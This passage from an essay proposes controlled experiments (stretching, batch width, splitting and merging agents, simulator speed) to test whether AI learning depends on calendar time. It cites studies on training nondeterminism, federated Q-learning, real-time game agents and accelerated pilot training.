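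Even a million copies have to wait for slow results, such as the effects of advice that takes a company a year to carry out. Patel expects calendar time to matter commercially. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from their work for customers, he argues, a company would lose four months of learning during such a gap, and a competitor with a weaker model could use those months to catch up. A company with more customers could make up for some of the loss by gathering more experience each month, but it would still have to wait to see the results of its advice.

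## Tests that would tell the claims apart

Comparing a child with a language model settles little about whether learning needs time, because the two also differ in data, body, goals and learning rule. If time and these four factors each have two settings, there are 32 possible kinds of learner, and this comparison covers only two.

Engineers can copy a program, pause it, and run it again with one thing changed. The table lists what each claim predicts for four experiments that would use this ability. The world-speed experiment has two rows because it has two versions.

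| Experiment | Strong claim | Middle claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch: idle time added to the same training | The stretched run is better | No difference | No difference |
| Width against depth: fewer, larger updates | No difference if the runs last equally long | Below some number of updates, ability falls | No prediction, since fast chips can make either run short |
| Split and merge: ten agents with 100 hours each against one with 1,000 | The single agent is better if it also takes longer | The ten fall behind if 100 hours is too short a chain, however often they merge | The ten do as well, unless a lesson takes over 100 hours to arrive |
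| World speed, agent and world sped up together | Learning takes as many real hours as before | Hours fall in proportion | Hours fall in proportion |
| World speed, only the world sped up | Learning takes as many real hours as before | Hours fall until the agent's own updates are the bottleneck | Hours fall as long as the agent is mostly waiting for results |

The middle and weak claims can both be true, so a result that supports one needn't count against the other.

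### Stretch

Two copies of a program start from the same weights and receive the same batches and random numbers. One trains for a day without a break. The other pauses for 99 seconds after every second of work, so it takes 100 days. The experimenters then compare the two sets of weights digit by digit, and the copies' scores on any test they choose.

The argument from clock speed implies that the weights must match if the program is deterministic, so in practice the experiment tests whether the program is deterministic. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that divide up a sum differently can therefore get different totals. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning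 applications* (2024) describes 1,000 runs of the same training, which produced 1,000 different sets of weights with similar losses. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of chip can be about equally accurate and still make very different predictions. Someone who compared a slow old chip with a fast new one would probably find a difference and might mistake it for an effect of time.

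*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights whose training avoids this problem. The training software adds numbers in the same order on every machine, so anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. The ordinary computer is much slower than the original cluster, so each match is in effect a small stretch experiment that provides evidence against the strong claim. Repeating the whole run on one ordinary computer isn't feasible, but many people could divide the steps among themselves, and matching every step would amount to matching the run.

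The gaps have to be empty. *Right Time to Learn* (2025) applies the spacing effect to neural networks by putting an interval between training a teacher network and training the student that imitates it. If the teacher keeps training during the interval, the student learns from a different teacher, and the experiment no longer isolates time. In an animal, the gap is never empty. *The right time to learn* (2016), a review of spaced learning, reports that models of the chemical signals inside neurons predict better learning from irregular intervals, which would make no sense if waiting alone produced the benefit.

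### Width against depth

All the runs in this experiment start from the same weights and use the same data and total computation. One run makes 100,000 updates. The others make 10,000, 1,000 and 100, using correspondingly larger batches. The experimenters tune the settings separately for each run and add idle time to the shorter ones so that they all take the same time. They measure how well each model handles new problems and how quickly it then learns an unfamiliar subject.

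The OLMo runs by Merrill and colleagues came close to this for text, but they included only one run of each kind. In reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues divided a fixed budget of attempts in different ways, while Liu and colleagues widened the BroRL run only after 3,000 narrow steps. Both projects began with trained language models, so a better test would start with an untrained learner.

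The test would also need many more runs. Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point. The experimenters would need about 16 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real one-point difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect a difference of a third of a point, about the size of the gap in the BroRL experiment, they would need about 140 of each.

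Finding a minimum number of updates wouldn't settle the matter either, because a better optimizer might lower it. The middle claim would gain support if the minimum stayed about the same across several optimizers and orders of material. To be testable, the claim must specify a minimum number of updates. Otherwise, however few updates a run needs, its defenders can reply that the true minimum is lower. If they say that some ability takes at least 10,000 updates and a model trained from random weights acquires it in 1,000, they are wrong about that ability.

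### Split and merge

One test would compare a single agent that gets 1,000 hours of experience with groups of ten copies that get 100 hours each. The copies would merge every hour, every ten hours, or only once at the end. Total experience, computation and starting weights would stay the same. The test should include problems that require combining what different copies learned. Another group of ten could run at a tenth of the speed, so that it also takes 1,000 hours of real time. If the strong claim is right, this group should do better than the copies running at full speed.

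DiLoCo did something similar with text, but its copies didn't choose what they read. For agents that act, there is a theorem about Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. A reward n steps ahead counts at γⁿ of its full value, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that a group of such agents learns no faster than one alone unless they merge their tables at least about 1/(1 − γ) times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also found a method that gives the full benefit with only about that many merges, so each of ten agents needs a tenth of the experience that one alone would need.

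If this carries over to more complicated learners, the right merging interval depends on how far ahead the agents have to plan. But the proof assumes that every agent can try any action in any situation. No agent has to find its own way to the upper floor, so the theorem doesn't cover the separate habits that make merging risky.

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) describes an experiment with the same ten-to-one ratio. Ten agents answered 50 questions each and shared their successful attempts and the rules they had drawn from them. The reported success rate was 62%, which a single agent needed 500 questions to match. That score belongs to the last agent in each round, which could already use what the other nine had learned in that round. It therefore had almost the same history to draw on as the single agent, so one would expect a similar score whether or not parallel experience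 can replace serial experience.

The agents in *OpenKAGE* (2026) act in separate copies of a game world and share knowledge only at night. None can begin the next day until the whole group's knowledge is ready. Experimenters could vary the merging interval precisely by changing how many days pass between exchanges. But these agents, like the ten with the 50 questions, share written knowledge and skills in the form of programs, so experiments with them wouldn't test whether separately trained weights can be merged.

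### World speed

In one test, an agent practises in a simulator that runs at one, ten or a hundred times normal speed. In one version the agent speeds up with the simulator, and in the other it keeps its usual pace. The experimenters measure how many real hours of practice the agent needs to pass a test at normal speed. They have to record the speeds of the simulator and the agent separately, as *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) does in its analysis of environments that can't pause while an agent computes its next action.

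In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion weights to play two simple video games, Frogger and Snake. The game moved on after the model had written a set number of tokens (400, 200, 100 or 50), whether or not it had chosen a move. One version of the model had trained in a game that waited for it to move, and another in a game that started at 1,600 tokens per move and sped up every 40 updates. The table shows how often each version won a Frogger task it hadn't practised, crossing a busy road and coming back.

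| Tokens per game move | Trained in a waiting game | Trained in a moving game |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 69.3% |

The model in the waiting game lost only when a car hit it while it was still thinking, never because it made a bad move. The game's clock counts tokens, so only the ratio between the world's pace and the agent's matters, as with Kelso's metronome. The experiment doesn't show how pace affects the time needed to learn, because every version trained for 640 updates.

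An agent can fail in a fast world because its decisions come too late or because they are worse. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes in a shooting game. A small network learned to imitate a scripted player. The scripted player then had to wait before each decision for as long as the network would have taken. On one computer, waiting lowered the scripted player's accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and the network's worse decisions lowered accuracy by a further 6.3 to 8.6. On another computer, waiting had no measurable effect, but worse decisions still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Any test of world speed needs such a control, because otherwise it may attribute failures caused by a slow computer to the learner.

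Researchers have tested the case where only the world speeds up. In the 1970s, NASA engineers ran flight simulators at about one and a half times normal speed because test pilots said everything seemed to happen faster in the real aircraft. *Above Real-Time Training Applied to Air Combat Skills* (Crane, Guckenberger and colleagues, 1997) describes a test of the idea with F-16 pilots. Experienced pilots who practised at 1.5 times normal speed did as well on a radar task as those who did the same number of practice runs at normal speed, although they spent only two thirds as long in the simulator. Student pilots who used the higher speed to fit in 15 practice runs scored 82.5% on one of two measures, compared with 75.8% for those who did ten runs at normal speed. The difference on the other measure could have been due to chance.

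Crane and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which trainee air traffic controllers watched aircraft turn at 20 times normal speed. The trainees fitted about 260 practice turns into four hours instead of 32, and became better at starting turns correctly. A turn normally takes five minutes, so feedback is slow in the way the weak claim describes, and the simulator shortened that wait.

The results for beginners are less encouraging. Khan, Rossi and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of Above Real Time Training and Post Flight Feedback*, taught novices to make a level turn. Those who practised at 1.5 and then 2 times normal speed did worse on a normal-speed test than those who had practised at normal speed. When the researchers added two groups that had practised at the two speeds in the opposite order, the differences between training speeds were no longer statistically significant. With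 about five people per group, neither result is reliable. As with the chicks, the learners' brains kept their usual speed, so failure at double speed may only mean that the novices couldn't keep up. All these experiments lasted hours, so they provide little evidence about learning that takes years.

### Confounds and their controls

A poorly chosen learning rate can make either a wide or a deep run look bad. Cheng and colleagues found a good rate for batches of 1,024 attempts, then compared three rates for batches of 8,192. Multiplying the original rate by the square root of eight worked better than leaving it unchanged or multiplying it by eight. A rule like this is a reasonable start, but a proper control requires searching for the best rate at every batch size, with the same number of trials for each. Other settings need the same care, because penalties that kept the model varied and close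 to its starting point helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones.

Off-policy data, which comes from another learner or an older version of the same one, is a subtler problem. If a program collects 10,000 attempts at once and spreads them over ten updates, the last nine updates use attempts by an older version of the model. An experiment can control for this by making one update per set of attempts, or by keeping the age of the attempts equal in all runs. Shin and colleagues showed that the source of data can matter. Their network improved by about three percentage points after training on situations from its own play, labelled with what the scripted player would have done. The same number of extra situations from the scripted player's games didn't give the same gain. The split-and-merge experiment could therefore include another learner that trains only on recordings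 of the single agent's 1,000 hours. If it did as well as that agent, the content of the experience would be enough, even when the learner hadn't chosen the actions itself.

Test questions the learner has already seen measure memory instead of understanding. The ten memory-sharing agents seem to have worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so some of their success may have come from seeing another agent's answer. Experimenters can write new problems after training ends, or generate new game levels, but they should check that the levels differ. Shin and colleagues found that 200 random starting numbers produced only 103 different games, and 98 of the 200 led to the same one.

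### Measures that both sides could accept

Someone like Ana might accept a test of judgement in new social situations. An experiment that measures only skill at mathematics or video games won't persuade her, even if it is perfectly controlled. For example, an agent could work with strangers for several weeks and have to notice that a colleague is unhappy with a plan despite saying it is fine. Raters who know the people involved, but not how the agent was trained, would judge what it did. Another test could give the agent a three-month project and change the circumstances halfway so that the original plan no longer made sense. It would measure how soon the agent noticed and what it did next.

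Researchers should check such tests on people before using them on a machine. If twenty years in the world produce common sense, adults should do much better than ten-year-olds on a test of it. If they don't, the test is measuring something else. Shin and colleagues took a similar precaution before training any network, checking that their measure could separate scripted players known to differ in skill. Both sides should also agree in advance how large a difference would count, because a finding of "no difference" only rules out differences larger than some margin.

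The fairest test of the strong claim would put learners in two simulated societies, in each of which everyone, including the teachers, runs at the same speed. One society would run at normal speed for three months, and the other would go through the same three months in a day. If the fast learners did as well on tests that the claim's defenders had chosen, the defenders should concede or explain why an effect that did not appear with a ninetyfold difference in time would appear after twenty years. If the slow learners repeatedly did better, the claim's opponents would have to concede unless they could find some part of the program that depends on the clock.

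To test the weak claim, experimenters could give some learners only recordings and simulations, and give others conversations with real people as well. If the first group showed equally good judgement with strangers, live company would matter much less than Chiang thinks. If real conversations did help, the experimenters could compare 1,000 held on the same day with ten rounds of 100, where the learner absorbs each round before starting the next. If the ten rounds worked better, that would be evidence for what Reed calls serial time. If the single day worked just as well, the learner would need to talk to many people, but not to know them for long.
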